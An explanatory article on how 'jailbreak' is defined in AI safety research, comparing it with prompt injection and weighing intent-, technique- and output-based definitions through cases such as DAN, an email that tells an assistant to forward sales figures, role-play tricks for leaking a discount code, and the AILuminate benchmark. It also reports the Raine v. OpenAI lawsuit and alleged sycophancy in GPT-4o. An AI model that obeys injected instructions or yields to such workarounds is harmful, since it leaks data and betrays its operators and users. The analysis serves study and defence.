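# Competing definitions of a jailbreak in AI safety research

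## What does "jailbreak" mean when it is said of an AI model?

In AI safety research, a jailbreak is roughly a way of getting an AI model to produce something its developer meant it to withhold. Depending on the speaker, the word can mean a kind of prompt (the text a user sends to a model), an act by a user, or an event in which a model gives a forbidden reply. The difference matters little in casual conversation, but it becomes important when someone has to count jailbreaks or decide whether one occurred, as in the June 2026 dispute over whether "fix this code" was a jailbreak of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

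### How a model comes to refuse

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from a vast body of text to continue whatever text they receive. After this first stage of training, a model does not consistently refuse requests. The developer then trains it further, on example conversations and ratings of its replies, until it behaves like an assistant. This includes safety training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. In a typical round, people or another AI system compare several replies to the same request and pick the one that best fits the developer's guidelines, and the training makes similar replies more likely. After enough rounds, the model answers some requests with a refusal, a reply in which it declines to do what the user asked.

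A refusal of this kind is a learned tendency, not the result of checking the request against a list of banned subjects. The model can fail to refuse, for instance when its training to follow instructions conflicts with that tendency.

Many developers therefore add safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests or replies and block some of them. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model can add restrictions in a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), reports that Meta's Llama 2 strongly resisted harmful requests even without a system prompt, so its caution came from training. The series also describes a set of restrictions that OpenAI wrote in a prompt for ChatGPT's image generator.

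All these mechanisms are safeguards meant to enforce a policy, which is the set of written or implied rules about what the model should not produce. A policy may be a long published document or just what a sensible person would assume the company wants.

People write a policy in terms of meaning and purpose, but safeguards such as training and classifiers only approximate it from examples, so they sometimes allow what the policy forbids or block what it permits. Willison mentions users who worry about tripping a safety filter by asking how to "kill" all the Apache processes on a server, which just means stopping a common web server program. No plausible policy forbids the question. If a filter blocks it and the user asks how to "stop" the processes instead, the user has got past a safeguard without breaking any rule. That counts as a jailbreak if the definition refers to safeguards but not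 if it refers to policy, and a phrase like "bypassing the guardrails" could mean either.

### From phones to chatbots

The word "jailbreak" is older than chatbots and may come from Unix, an operating system on which an administrator can confine a program to a "jail", a closed-off part of the file system. A user with the right tools can sometimes break out. The word became widely known after 2007 through the iPhone, when owners exploited flaws in Apple's software to remove the company's restrictions and install programs that Apple did not offer. Apple fixed the flaws in its updates, and hobbyists looked for new ones.

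OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks users were sharing prompts that got it to answer requests it would normally refuse. The best known, DAN (short for "Do Anything Now"), told the model to play a character not bound by the rules. Users kept rewriting it through early 2023 as older versions stopped working. They called this jailbreaking, and the borrowed term fits because here too a company set limits and then patched the workarounds its users found. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes the cycle as something of an arms race, with developers updating safeguards and jailbreakers updating prompts.

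Jailbreaking a phone changes the phone, but a jailbreak prompt leaves the model as it was. The phone's owner gains root access, meaning full administrative control, and anyone can confirm this by installing a program that Apple does not allow. After a jailbreak prompt, the next user meets the same refusals, and the same user may meet them again in a new conversation. People can examine only the prompt, the reply, and whatever they can guess about the person who wrote the prompt, so they have had to decide which of these determines whether a jailbreak occurred.

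### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

Security researchers already had a related term, "prompt injection", when chatbot jailbreaks appeared. Willison coined it in September 2022, and by March 2024 he was complaining that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking.

Willison defines jailbreaking as the class of attacks that attempt to subvert safety filters built into the model itself. Prompt injection, by contrast, is an attack on an application built on top of a model. The application combines the developer's trusted instructions with untrusted text from elsewhere in a single prompt, and the model may then treat the untrusted text as further instructions. Willison holds that there is no prompt injection unless trusted and untrusted text are combined in this way. The name echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

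Willison's standard illustration is an assistant that reads its owner's email. A stranger sends a message containing an instruction to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address, and the assistant reads it and complies. The owner has no part in the attack. The assistant should forward emails when its owner asks, but here it obeyed the wrong person, and training a model to decline dangerous subjects doesn't prevent that.

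A prompt injection can happen without anyone intending harm. Willison describes a programmer who gave the documentation for one of Willison's tools to a chatbot that looks up relevant passages before it answers. When the programmer asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot replied in the voice of a gerbil. It had retrieved a passage from the release notes that showed an example of the tool being used to tell a model to pretend to be a witty gerbil. Willison called this an accidental prompt injection attack. The word "attack" fits poorly here if an attack requires an attacker, and "jailbreak" has the same problem.

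Sources also differ on what counts as prompt injection. In *jailbreak*, an October 2026 entry in a glossary for programmers, Leodanis Pozo Ramos divides it into a direct form, in which the user supplies the rogue instructions, and an indirect form, in which a third party plants them in a web page, document or other material that the system takes in. Willison's original definition covers both. But in an October 2025 post that Willison quotes, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, explained the term by describing only instructions hidden in websites, emails and other sources. This narrower sense most clearly distinguishes prompt injection from a jailbreak, which comes from the user rather than from outside text.

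Jailbreaking and prompt injection still overlap in practice. When a product's restrictions are written in the system prompt, a user who gets the model to ignore them is doing both. Willison also points out that jailbreaking methods can defeat defences against prompt injection, particularly those that rely on an AI system to detect the attack.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, keeps a much-cited list of the main security risks in language-model applications. The 2025 edition classed jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. As Pozo Ramos reports the entry, it is the form in which an attacker's inputs make the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. The grouping is reasonable from an application developer's point of view, because in both cases some text has made the model act against its instructions. The word "entirely" is harder to defend. Taken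 literally, it excludes a prompt that extracts one forbidden answer from a model that still refuses everything else, which most people would call a jailbreak. OWASP (2026) has since published a new edition of the list, in which prompt injection again ranks first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

Other writers have changed their minds or been inconsistent about how the two terms relate. Learn Prompting, a site that teaches people to write prompts, carries an account by a writer who dropped an earlier view of the terms after a public exchange that included Willison. IBM's explainer on prompt injection calls prompt injection and jailbreaking distinct techniques that can each help the other, but IBM's *AI jailbreak* lists prompt injection as a jailbreaking technique, the reverse of OWASP's classification.

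The disagreement has practical consequences. Willison warns that a company that buys a "prompt injection" detector may get one trained on jailbreaks. Such a detector might catch a user who wraps a request for a dangerous recipe in a sentimental story but miss the email that asks for the sales figures. Counts of prompt injections also depend on the definition, since OWASP's includes every jailbreak and Willison's excludes most of them.

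### What a definition can rest on

Even people who distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection use "jailbreak" in several senses. The glossary entry by Pozo Ramos describes an adversarial prompt "crafted to bypass" a system's policies or guardrails so that the system produces disallowed or unintended behaviour. This description combines an aim (to bypass), a way of making the prompt (crafted) and a kind of reply (disallowed). The famous cases have all three, so the definitions agree on them, but they disagree on cases where one is missing.

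An intent-based definition requires a user who means to get around the restrictions. Willison's wording is close to this, since an attack that *attempts* to subvert a filter is still an attack when it fails. Under a technique-based definition, a jailbreak is a particular way of writing or changing a prompt, such as assigning the model a role or putting the request into code. Under an output-based definition, a jailbreak has occurred when the reply violates the policy. OWASP's wording is partly output-based, because the model must have disregarded its protocols, but it also mentions an attacker.

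None of these works without a rule to measure against. A reply can only be a violation if a policy forbids it. Similarly, a user can only intend to get around restrictions if there are restrictions, and a definition based on intent has to specify whether these are the company's written rules or the blocks its software imposes in practice. The form of a prompt isn't enough by itself either. People often ask models to play characters for games or language practice, and a role-play prompt is only suspect when it is used to get something the model would otherwise decline.

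An invented case shows how much the definitions' verdicts can differ. A garden shop has a chatbot on its website. The shop's instructions to the bot include a discount code for newsletter subscribers and forbid it to reveal the code in the chat. Willison would probably speak of prompt injection here, since the rule is in the shop's instructions and not in the model's training, but the disagreement below would be the same wherever the rule was. The bot refuses a direct request for the code. The table gives each definition's verdict on what might happen next.

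| What happens | Intent-based | Technique-based | Output-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a refusal, a customer asks for a short play in which a cashier reads the code aloud. The bot writes it and includes the code. | Jailbreak | Jailbreak | Jailbreak |
| The same customer makes the same request, but the bot puts a made-up code in the play. | Failed attempt | Jailbreak prompt, without effect | No jailbreak |
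| A drama teacher who has never heard of the code asks for a play with a cashier in it. The bot includes the real code. | No jailbreak | Jailbreak, if fiction is on the list of techniques | Jailbreak |
| A new customer asks whether there is any way to pay less today. The bot gives the code. | No jailbreak | No jailbreak | Jailbreak |
| After a refusal, a customer asks what to type in the box at the checkout to get the spring offer. The bot gives the code. | Jailbreak | Depends on whether ordinary words can be a technique | Jailbreak |

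The shopkeeper loses the same discount whether the code goes to the new customer or to the one who asked for a play, so someone trying to stop leaks has good reason to look only at the replies. A shopkeeper deciding whom to ban from the chat would look at users' aims instead, and would not ban the drama teacher. An engineer writing a filter for suspicious messages has only the prompt to examine, and would find little to flag in a polite question about the checkout box.

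That question is plain rewording, which means asking for the same thing in other ordinary words, with no special format, code, role or template. It is the hardest row to settle because the customer clearly wanted to get round the refusal and got the code, but only changed the prompt in the way people ordinarily do when a first question fails.

A further complication is that a safeguard may block something the policy allows. Suppose the shop also installs a crude filter that blocks every message containing the word "discount", even though it openly advertises lower prices for students. A student asks about the student discount, and the filter blocks the message. The student guesses why, asks whether students pay less, and gets a correct answer. Because the student meant to get round the filter and succeeded, this is a small jailbreak by intent, even though the shop's policy allowed both the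 question and the answer.

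## Must the user intend to get round the rules?

Several of the field's more formal definitions depend on the user's intent, as the verdict on the student at the garden shop did, but they differ on what the user must intend.

### Three published definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", for example by getting round refusals to enable misuse. In a direct prompting attack, the system's primary user carries out the attack by sending it queries. The definition therefore excludes attacks in which a stranger's email hijacks somebody else's assistant, which NIST classes as indirect prompt injection. The definition doesn't require a forbidden reply, and NIST elsewhere refers to a "successful jailbreak",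 which implies that some jailbreaks fail.

NIST doesn't always use the word in this sense. Its passage on poisoned training data describes a word or phrase that an attacker plants during training and that "acts as a universal jailbreak" when someone later submits it to the model. Here "jailbreak" refers to the text and its effect, and a user could in principle type that text by accident.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, define jailbreaking as the strategic manipulation of prompts "with an intent to bypass" the ethical, legal or other constraints that developers impose. Their definition requires the user to manipulate the prompt in some way, as well as to have that intent. Someone who sends the same forbidden question twenty times, word for word, in the hope that the model will eventually answer means to get past the refusal and so fits NIST's wording. That person probably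 doesn't fit Yu and colleagues' definition, however, because they haven't manipulated the prompt.

*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) defines misalignment as a system's failure to follow its developers' intent, and an attack as "malicious and deliberate misalignment" of a model. A jailbreak is the act of giving the model malicious text in order to misalign it. In the paper's notation, a model M receives the developer's instructions p joined to the user's input x, and the aligned output is M(p.x). The attacker replaces x with a malicious input, hoping that the output will belong to a task other than the developer's.

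Rao and colleagues give the example of a translation app whose developer has told the model to translate English sentences into Spanish. A user types an English sentence asking for the Hindi translation of "Hello". The app should translate that whole sentence into Spanish. If it produces Hindi instead, they say the user has jailbroken it. Willison would call this prompt injection, but Rao and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably.

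A Hindi greeting harms nobody, so "malicious" here can mean little more than "contrary to what the developer wanted". Whether the example counts as a jailbreak also depends heavily on the user's state of mind. A tourist who mistook the app for a general assistant might type the same sentence and get the same Hindi reply. By the letter of the definition, that would be misalignment without an attack, and so not a jailbreak.

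### What the attacker wanted and what happened

Rao and colleagues sort attackers' aims into three kinds: leaking information that the user shouldn't have, producing content that goes against the system's principles, and making the system worse at its job. They then use the same categories for what an attack actually causes, because the two can come apart. An attack can end in three ways:

1. The system departs from its developers' goals, and the attacker gets the intended result.
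2. The system departs from its developers' goals, but the attacker doesn't get the intended result. Rao and colleagues' example is an attempt to extract the developer's hidden instructions that makes the system stop producing any output.
3. The system keeps to its developers' goals, and the attack fails.

Suppose a customer tries to get a discount code from a garden shop's chatbot and gets a rude limerick instead. Someone who asks whether the safeguards held will record a failure of the system, because the chatbot produced rude text, while someone who asks whether the attacker succeeded will record a failed attack, because the customer still has to pay full price.

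Rao and colleagues had human annotators label a sample of 800 attempts across four models, recording whether each output strayed from the developer's task and whether it achieved the attack's goal. For every model, outputs strayed from the task more often than they achieved the attack's goal.

| Model | Output strayed from the task | Attacker's aim satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 58% | 11% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 34% | 20% |
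| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 18% |
| code-davinci-002 | 27% | 13% |

OPT looks like the easiest of the four models to attack on the first measure and the hardest on the second, probably because a weak model is easily diverted from its original task but is also bad at carrying out the attacker's. All four models are long out of date, so the rates are only of historical interest, but the same reversal could make any ranking of models misleading if the measure isn't specified.

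Rao and colleagues define a jailbreak by what the attacker is trying to do, so a failed attempt is still a jailbreak. Yet they say that in the third outcome the system "is not jailbroken", using the word to refer to the result. Two readers could therefore accept the definition and still disagree about whether to count failures.

### Intent to harm and intent to get past a refusal

"Intent" can mean the intent to cause harm or the intent to get past a safeguard, such as a refusal. Writers often don't distinguish between the two.

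A security tester intends to get round a chatbot's rules but not to do harm. The same was presumably true of the 92 people Yu and colleagues recruited for a study approved by an ethics board, since they tried to jailbreak chatbots because researchers had asked them to. Even inexperienced participants often succeeded. A criminal who openly asks a chatbot for a fake invoice intends harm without trying to get round the rules, and may not even know that a rule forbids the request.

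The published definitions give different verdicts on these people:

| Who is asking | NIST | Yu and colleagues | Rao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tester who gets past refusals and has no use for the answers | Jailbreak | Jailbreak | Depends on the meaning of "malicious" |
| A criminal who asks openly for a fake invoice | No jailbreak | No jailbreak | Arguably a jailbreak |
| A criminal who hides the same request in a story | Jailbreak | Jailbreak | Jailbreak |
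| A user who gets a forbidden reply by accident | No jailbreak | No jailbreak | No jailbreak |

The first two entries for Rao and colleagues are uncertain because their definition uses the word "malicious". Taken literally, that word excludes the tester, and therefore also the 55 attacks that Rao and colleagues assembled for their own experiments. The open request for a fake invoice is malicious in the ordinary sense, and their list of attackers' aims includes obtaining content that helps the user do harm. But the criminal wants an invoice and may have no view on whether the model follows its developer's wishes.

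NIST defines a jailbreak by the intent to get past a restriction and mentions misuse only as an example. It considers intent to harm when discussing how a company might respond to attackers, suggesting that the response could include banning users "if their intentions appear malicious". This division seems sensible because it lets testers call what they find a jailbreak without being penalised like criminals.

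### The case for intent

In ordinary speech, an attack is something somebody does on purpose. If a bot reveals a secret to a customer who asked an innocent question, most people would say the bot had malfunctioned and would find it odd to say the customer had attacked it. An intent-based definition distinguishes this kind of malfunction from an attack. It also fits ordinary ideas about responsibility, since people usually blame someone who climbs a fence more than someone who wanders through a gap in it.

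Intent-based definitions also have practical advantages. They include failed attempts, which a company has good reason to track. A user who has tried forty ways of getting a forbidden answer is worth attention even if the model refused every time, but a count of forbidden replies would not include that user. Unlike a list of known techniques, intent-based definitions don't go out of date when somebody invents a new one.

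Critics can accept the point about the user's blame but deny that it settles whether the safeguard was good enough. A fence round a swimming pool exists partly to stop children who want to reach the water, so pointing out that a child climbed it deliberately does little to excuse a low fence.

A definition that counts attempts also covers many trivial ones. Someone who responds to a refusal with "please, I really need this" is trying to get past it, and Rao and colleagues list pleading and insistence as a jailbreak technique. On a strict reading, many ordinary users would count as jailbreakers. A defender of the definition could require the user to know that the request is forbidden, not just that the model declined it, but this makes the user's state of mind even harder to establish.

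### The case against

The most obvious objection to requiring intent is that a model receives the user's text but has no access to the purpose behind it. If a tourist and an attacker send a translation app the same sentence, a filter that checks only that sentence can't distinguish between them.

The usual reply is that the difficulty of detecting intent is no reason to leave it out of the definition. Courts routinely infer intent from conduct. For a chatbot user, that conduct might be repeatedly rewording a request after a refusal or opening a new account after a ban. This reply works well for an investigator with weeks of records, but it is much less useful for a safety classifier, which has to produce a result within moments and may see only one message.

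People also lie about their aims. Yu and colleagues collected 448 jailbreak prompts from forums and other websites and put ten of them in a category called "Disguised Intent", in which the user claims, for instance, to be doing research or making a joke. In tests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, these prompts were not refused outright about 21% of the time. The other categories ranged from 20% to 29%, so on those older models a short cover story worked about as well as some far longer and more elaborate prompts. A genuine researcher might truthfully write much the same sentence.

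Companies can respond by checking who the user is instead of relying on the user's stated purpose. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, through which approved users can get access with adjusted safeguards. This works for people with an employer and a professional reason to ask, but it can't help with the anonymous majority, whose stated purposes nobody has checked.

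For researchers, the most important objection to requiring intent is that test prompts have no real user behind them. Yu and colleagues wrote 161 forbidden questions based on OpenAI's published policies, and nobody on the team wanted the answers. NIST also describes automated set-ups in which one model writes the attacks, another receives them and a third judges the replies, without needing a human to refine anything.

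If a jailbreak requires intent to harm, none of this testing involves one. If it requires only intent to get past a refusal, the testing can qualify, because a researcher who writes a test prompt, or sets a program to write thousands, means it to defeat the safeguards. Yu and colleagues defined jailbreaks by intent, but the intent was the same in every trial, so it could not help them tell one result from another. They scored the jailbreaks by reading the replies. They held that the attacker ultimately judges whether a reply meets the goal, and employed six annotators to stand in for that attacker. Their main success rate counted every reply that was not a denial, even one with little or no useful information.

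### What the terms of use forbid

Companies that offer chatbots have to put some version of this into their contracts, and their versions differ. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025 and found substantial variation.

Anthropic's current policy has an explicit intent condition. It forbids users to "intentionally bypass or interfere with" restrictions or guardrails without prior authorization, and it names jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples of instructing a model to produce harmful outputs. It also states that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". That protects the student whose first question triggered the shop's filter. The second question, which the student phrased to avoid the filter, is a less clear case. The reference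 to harmful outputs suggests that Anthropic has something worse in mind, but the clause is broad enough to cover the student.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "circumventing our safeguards". They don't mention intent, although "circumventing" arguably implies some purpose. They also forbid "unsolicited safety testing", so an independent tester who means no harm can break two rules unless OpenAI has granted an exception. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) go further in treating the intent to get round the rules and the intent to do harm as the same. They forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" and list this as an example of illegal, harmful or abusive activity.

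Neither company requires an intent to harm. This makes sense for a company, which can't observe a user's motive and wants to be able to close an account without proving one. But it means a breach of the terms is weak evidence that the user meant to do anything wrong.

### Raine v. OpenAI

A California lawsuit has put one of these clauses before a court. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they brought claims for wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

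OpenAI filed its answer to the family's complaint on 25 November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company also argued that he had broken the terms of use by intentionally working around the safety filters, and that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to do so. OpenAI cited the clause against bypassing protective measures, which is still in its terms.

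The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, he said OpenAI was faulting the teenager for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". The family also accuses the company of releasing the model, GPT-4o, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users.

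The two sides partly disagree about what counts as circumvention. OpenAI focuses on the user's intent and argues that he got round the safeguards by hiding his purpose. Edelson focuses on how the product behaved, and if ChatGPT responded as its makers had built it to, it is hard to say what the user got round. Intent to harm other people is not at issue. The person who allegedly evaded the safeguards was the one they were there to protect, so the comparison with the pool fence has some force. Even if the court accepts everything OpenAI says about the user's intentions, it could still find the safeguards inadequate.

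Outsiders can't easily judge the teenager's intentions. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*, OpenAI says the complaint quoted his chats selectively, but it gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that at the end of January a San Francisco judge coordinated Raine and 12 other lawsuits so that they could share evidence-gathering and legal rulings. In July, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that there could soon be 50 or more suits, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*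 (2026), and it was still unclear whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

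## Is a jailbreak defined by how the prompt was changed?

Researchers who test a model often have no real user whose intentions they can examine, but they know the original request and the final prompt. Many of their definitions of a jailbreak are therefore based on how the prompt differs from the request.

### The definition step by step

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, give a formal version. They treat the model as a function M that takes a prompt and returns a reply. In slightly simpler symbols than theirs, the steps are:

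1. Start with a harmful request P that the model would normally refuse.
2. Apply a transformation T to get a new prompt, P′ = T(P).
3. Send P′ to the model and collect the reply, R = M(P′).
4. Show R and P to a judge, which may be a person or a program. The jailbreak has succeeded if the judge finds that R fulfils the malicious intent expressed in P.

In the garden shop example, P could be "What is the newsletter discount code?" and P′ could be the customer's request for a play in which a cashier reads the code aloud. The judge checks the play against the original question, so the attempt fails if the code is made up.

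Xu and colleagues explain that the judge sees P rather than P′ because the transformation may change the text so much that P′ no longer reliably shows what the attacker wanted. A judge who saw only the request for a play might accept any competent play, including one with a made-up code. If T had put the request into a cipher, the judge might not be able to read it. Judging against P also lets a tester try twenty disguises for one request and hold all the replies to the same standard.

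*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives an earlier and less formal version. It defines a jailbreak attack as submitting "a modified prompt P′" in an attempt to get an on-topic response to a prompt P that calls for restricted behaviour. Restricted behaviour is whatever the model's safety training taught it to avoid.

The two versions, though almost identical in appearance, can classify the same prompt differently. Xu and colleagues start from a request that the model would refuse, while Wei and colleagues start from one that it was trained to avoid. Training sometimes fails, so a model may readily answer a request it was trained to avoid. Rewriting that request would still be an attack under Wei and colleagues' version, but not under Xu and colleagues', because the model would not have refused the original.

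They also score replies differently. Wei and colleagues use three labels: the model refused, it gave an on-topic response to P, or the result was unclear. Their example of an unclear result is a bath bomb recipe in reply to a question about bombs. They don't score the accuracy of on-topic responses because they are interested in whether the model refuses. They would arguably count the play with the made-up code as a success, since the bot went along with the request. Xu and colleagues would count it as a failure, because the customer still doesn't have the real code.

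Both versions mention the attacker's intent, but a program can carry out all four steps without any information about anyone's state of mind. This is a large part of their appeal to people who run tests.

The formula fits some attacks better than others. Xu and colleagues compare 34 published attack methods, and a few of them work over several turns of conversation, each of which may look harmless. These attacks have no single P′ unless we treat the whole conversation as the prompt.

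### Any change, or only certain changes?

The formula does not limit T. On a broad reading, any change to a refused request can make it a jailbreak, even a change of one word, while on a strict reading only recognised types of change count. These are usually assumed roles, encodings, ready-made templates and machine-optimised text. Machine-optimised text consists of strings that a program found by trying many variants and keeping those that made a refusal less likely.

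The problem with the broad reading is that, for any two prompts, some function turns the first into the second. If P is "What is the newsletter discount code?", then the new customer who asked the garden shop's bot whether there was any way to pay less, and got the code, sent T(P) for *some* T. The customer didn't start from P, though, and Xu and colleagues do say that the attacker constructs P′ from P. A laboratory tester has P on file, but a real chat log may contain only P′, so an investigator has to guess which refused request it came from, if any. Without that history, the broad reading counts nearly every forbidden reply to anything other than a direct request, which makes it hard to distinguish from an output-based definition.

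The strict reading avoids this. The new customer's question contains no role, code or template, so it isn't a jailbreak, and anyone can see that from the prompt alone. However, someone has to write the list of features that make a prompt a jailbreak.

### Unchanged prompts and changed meanings

The notation used by Xu and colleagues allows T to leave the prompt unchanged (P′ = P), since a function can return its input. The word "modified" in the earlier definition seems to exclude this case, although Wei and colleagues tested unchanged prompts as a control. GPT-4 gave an on-topic response to one of the 32 unchanged requests (3%).

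Chatbots usually generate text partly at random, so they can refuse a request once and answer the same request later. It seems odd to credit that answer to a technique. Testers do better to use the answer rate for the unchanged prompt as a baseline and measure how much changing the prompt raises it.

Attacks that rely on repetition complicate the idea that a jailbreak is defined by how the prompt was changed. *Guarding the Guardrails*, by Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, sorts jailbreak techniques into seven families, drawing on earlier classifications and on an exercise in which 48 master's students attacked an Italian language model. One technique is "Instruction Repetition", in which the attacker repeats the same instruction until the model complies, without having to change a word of it. Another is writing in capital letters to simulate authority, which many people also do out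 of irritation, without thinking about safeguards.

The opposite case is a T that changes the meaning. If the customer's new prompt is "Do you have any offers for students?", the bot may answer, but the reply doesn't contain the code. A judge who compares the reply with P will correctly record a failure. This is another reason to show the judge the original request, since otherwise a tester could "defeat" any refusal by changing the subject.

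Changed prompts that ask for only part of what P requested are harder to judge. A customer could ask how many letters the code has and what the first one is. The answer reveals something the shop wanted to keep secret, but not everything P requested, so a judge limited to "true" or "false" has to decide how much counts as success. A reply that breaks some other rule, like the rude limerick, doesn't fulfil P, so the judge records no success.

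Requiring T to preserve the meaning of P might avoid these cases, but it would rule out too much. A request for a play differs in meaning from a question about a code, yet it is among the most familiar kinds of jailbreak. The important question seems to be whether a good reply to P′ would also answer P, and that depends on purpose as much as on wording.

### Who decides what is on the list?

Published lists of jailbreak techniques overlap a good deal but don't fully agree, and even one organisation's list can change quickly. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops shared tests for AI systems, published two classifications within four months.

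*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks into three classes. Template-based attacks put the request inside a prepared text, such as a fictional scene. Encoding-based attacks rewrite the request in a cipher, a little-used language or altered characters. Optimization-based attacks search for text that makes a forbidden reply more likely.

The second is by Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. It has four families:

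- **Perturbation** changes the surface of a request and keeps its meaning.
- **Encoding abuse** hides the request in a code or an unusual format.
- **Overt carriers** openly tell the model to drop its rules or play a role.
- **Composition and ordering** relies on how the parts of a prompt fit together, for instance by placing a harmless introduction before the forbidden part.

Perturbation includes a category called "local paraphrase and rewording", which covers synonyms, euphemisms and changes of grammatical voice. So a strict reader who uses this list has to count at least some plain rewording as a recognised technique. The list from October 2025 has no heading for plain rewording.

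| Classification | Top-level groups | Where ordinary rewording goes |
|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | 3 | No heading of its own |
| Maple and colleagues | 4 | "Local paraphrase and rewording", under perturbation |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | 7 | "Semantic Rewriting", under encoding and obfuscation |
| Xu and colleagues | 7 | "LLM-based" attacks, if another language model does the rewording |

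The last row has no obvious place for requests that a person rewords by hand. The third row groups paraphrasing with swapping letters for lookalikes. Wei and colleagues similarly listed both Pig Latin and synonyms, such as "pilfer" for "steal", as ways of obscuring a word. This grouping makes sense if the concern is whether safety training covers unfamiliar wording, but "pilfer" is an ordinary English word that hides nothing from a human reader.

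Maple and colleagues are unusually open about how they choose techniques for their list. They searched for work from 2015 to 2025 and kept sources that described an attack in enough detail to classify it. The working group can also admit a well-known attack more quickly if it agrees that the attack has had substantial press coverage, spread rapidly among practitioners or attracted interest from outside standards bodies. This rule is reasonable, because a test that ignored a famous attack would look out of date. But on a strict reading, it means that a prompt can become a jailbreak partly because journalists have written about it. The contributors include academics and employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which build models themselves.

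Maple and colleagues also use intent to decide which studies to include. They exclude studies of "benign noise without adversarial intent", which presumably covers things like accidental typing errors. Once a technique is on the list, though, they classify prompts only by observable features, so a company using the list to label its customers' messages couldn't tell a deliberate misspelling from a careless one.

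Their classification also requires each prompt to belong to exactly one category, so that different people will label it the same way. They leave out prompts that mix several techniques when none is clearly dominant. This makes the statistics tidier but less realistic, since most of the strongest fixed attacks that Wei and colleagues tested combined techniques.

### The AILuminate jailbreak benchmark

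Goel and colleagues used the modified-prompt definition in version 0.5 of the AILuminate jailbreak benchmark, released as a draft in October 2025. It is still the newest version found with results. The version 0.7 paper, from February 2026, describes a method but contains no scores, and MLCommons (2026) said it was not a benchmark release. MLCommons had planned version 1.0 for early 2026, but in June it still listed version 0.5 as its jailbreak benchmark.

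The text version starts with 1,200 requests in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, privacy and hate. The testers first send each request to a model unchanged. A judge, itself a language model, labels each reply "violating" or "non-violating", and the share of non-violating replies is the baseline, or safety score. An attack generator then applies every technique on the testers' list to every request. The testers send the resulting prompts to the same model, and the judge labels the replies in the same way, with the original request in view. The headline number is the difference:

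Resilience Gap = safe rate on unmodified prompts − safe rate on attack prompts

The judge's task differs slightly from the one in the formal definition. The judge decides whether the reply is hazardous, using P only as context, so it could label a reply hazardous even if the reply doesn't give the attacker what P requested.

Goel and colleagues tested 39 open-weight text models, which anyone can download. On average, 79.89% of replies were safe at baseline and 60.07% were safe under attack. Every model scored lower under attack. The benchmark also converts scores into five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Under attack, 35 of the 39 models dropped at least one grade, and six of them dropped two.

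These averages depend heavily on the list of techniques. Two techniques were very effective and the weakest had almost no effect, but the score weights them all equally. If one technique lowers a model's safe rate by 40 points and another by nothing, the average drop is 20. Adding a third technique that also has no effect would bring the average down to about 13 without making the model any safer. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend critically on which techniques testers choose. They withheld the names of both the models and the techniques, so outsiders can't recalculate the gap with a different selection.

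### How a weak model can have a small gap

MLCommons says that testing a jailbreak requires a standard set of prompts that models refuse, and that its safety prompts provide this set. They do so only in part. In the baseline, where the prompts were sent directly, the judge found about one in five replies to be a violation, so for those requests there was no refusal for a jailbreak to overcome.

This matters because the gap can never be larger than the baseline. Suppose testers send 100 forbidden requests to each of three hypothetical models, first directly and then with one technique. Assume that every safe reply is a refusal and that the technique never turns an answer into a refusal.

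| Model | Refuses direct requests | Refuses under attack | Resilience Gap | Refusals overcome | Forbidden replies under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 30 points | 30 of 90 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 10 points | 10 of 30 | 80 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 points | None to overcome | 100 |

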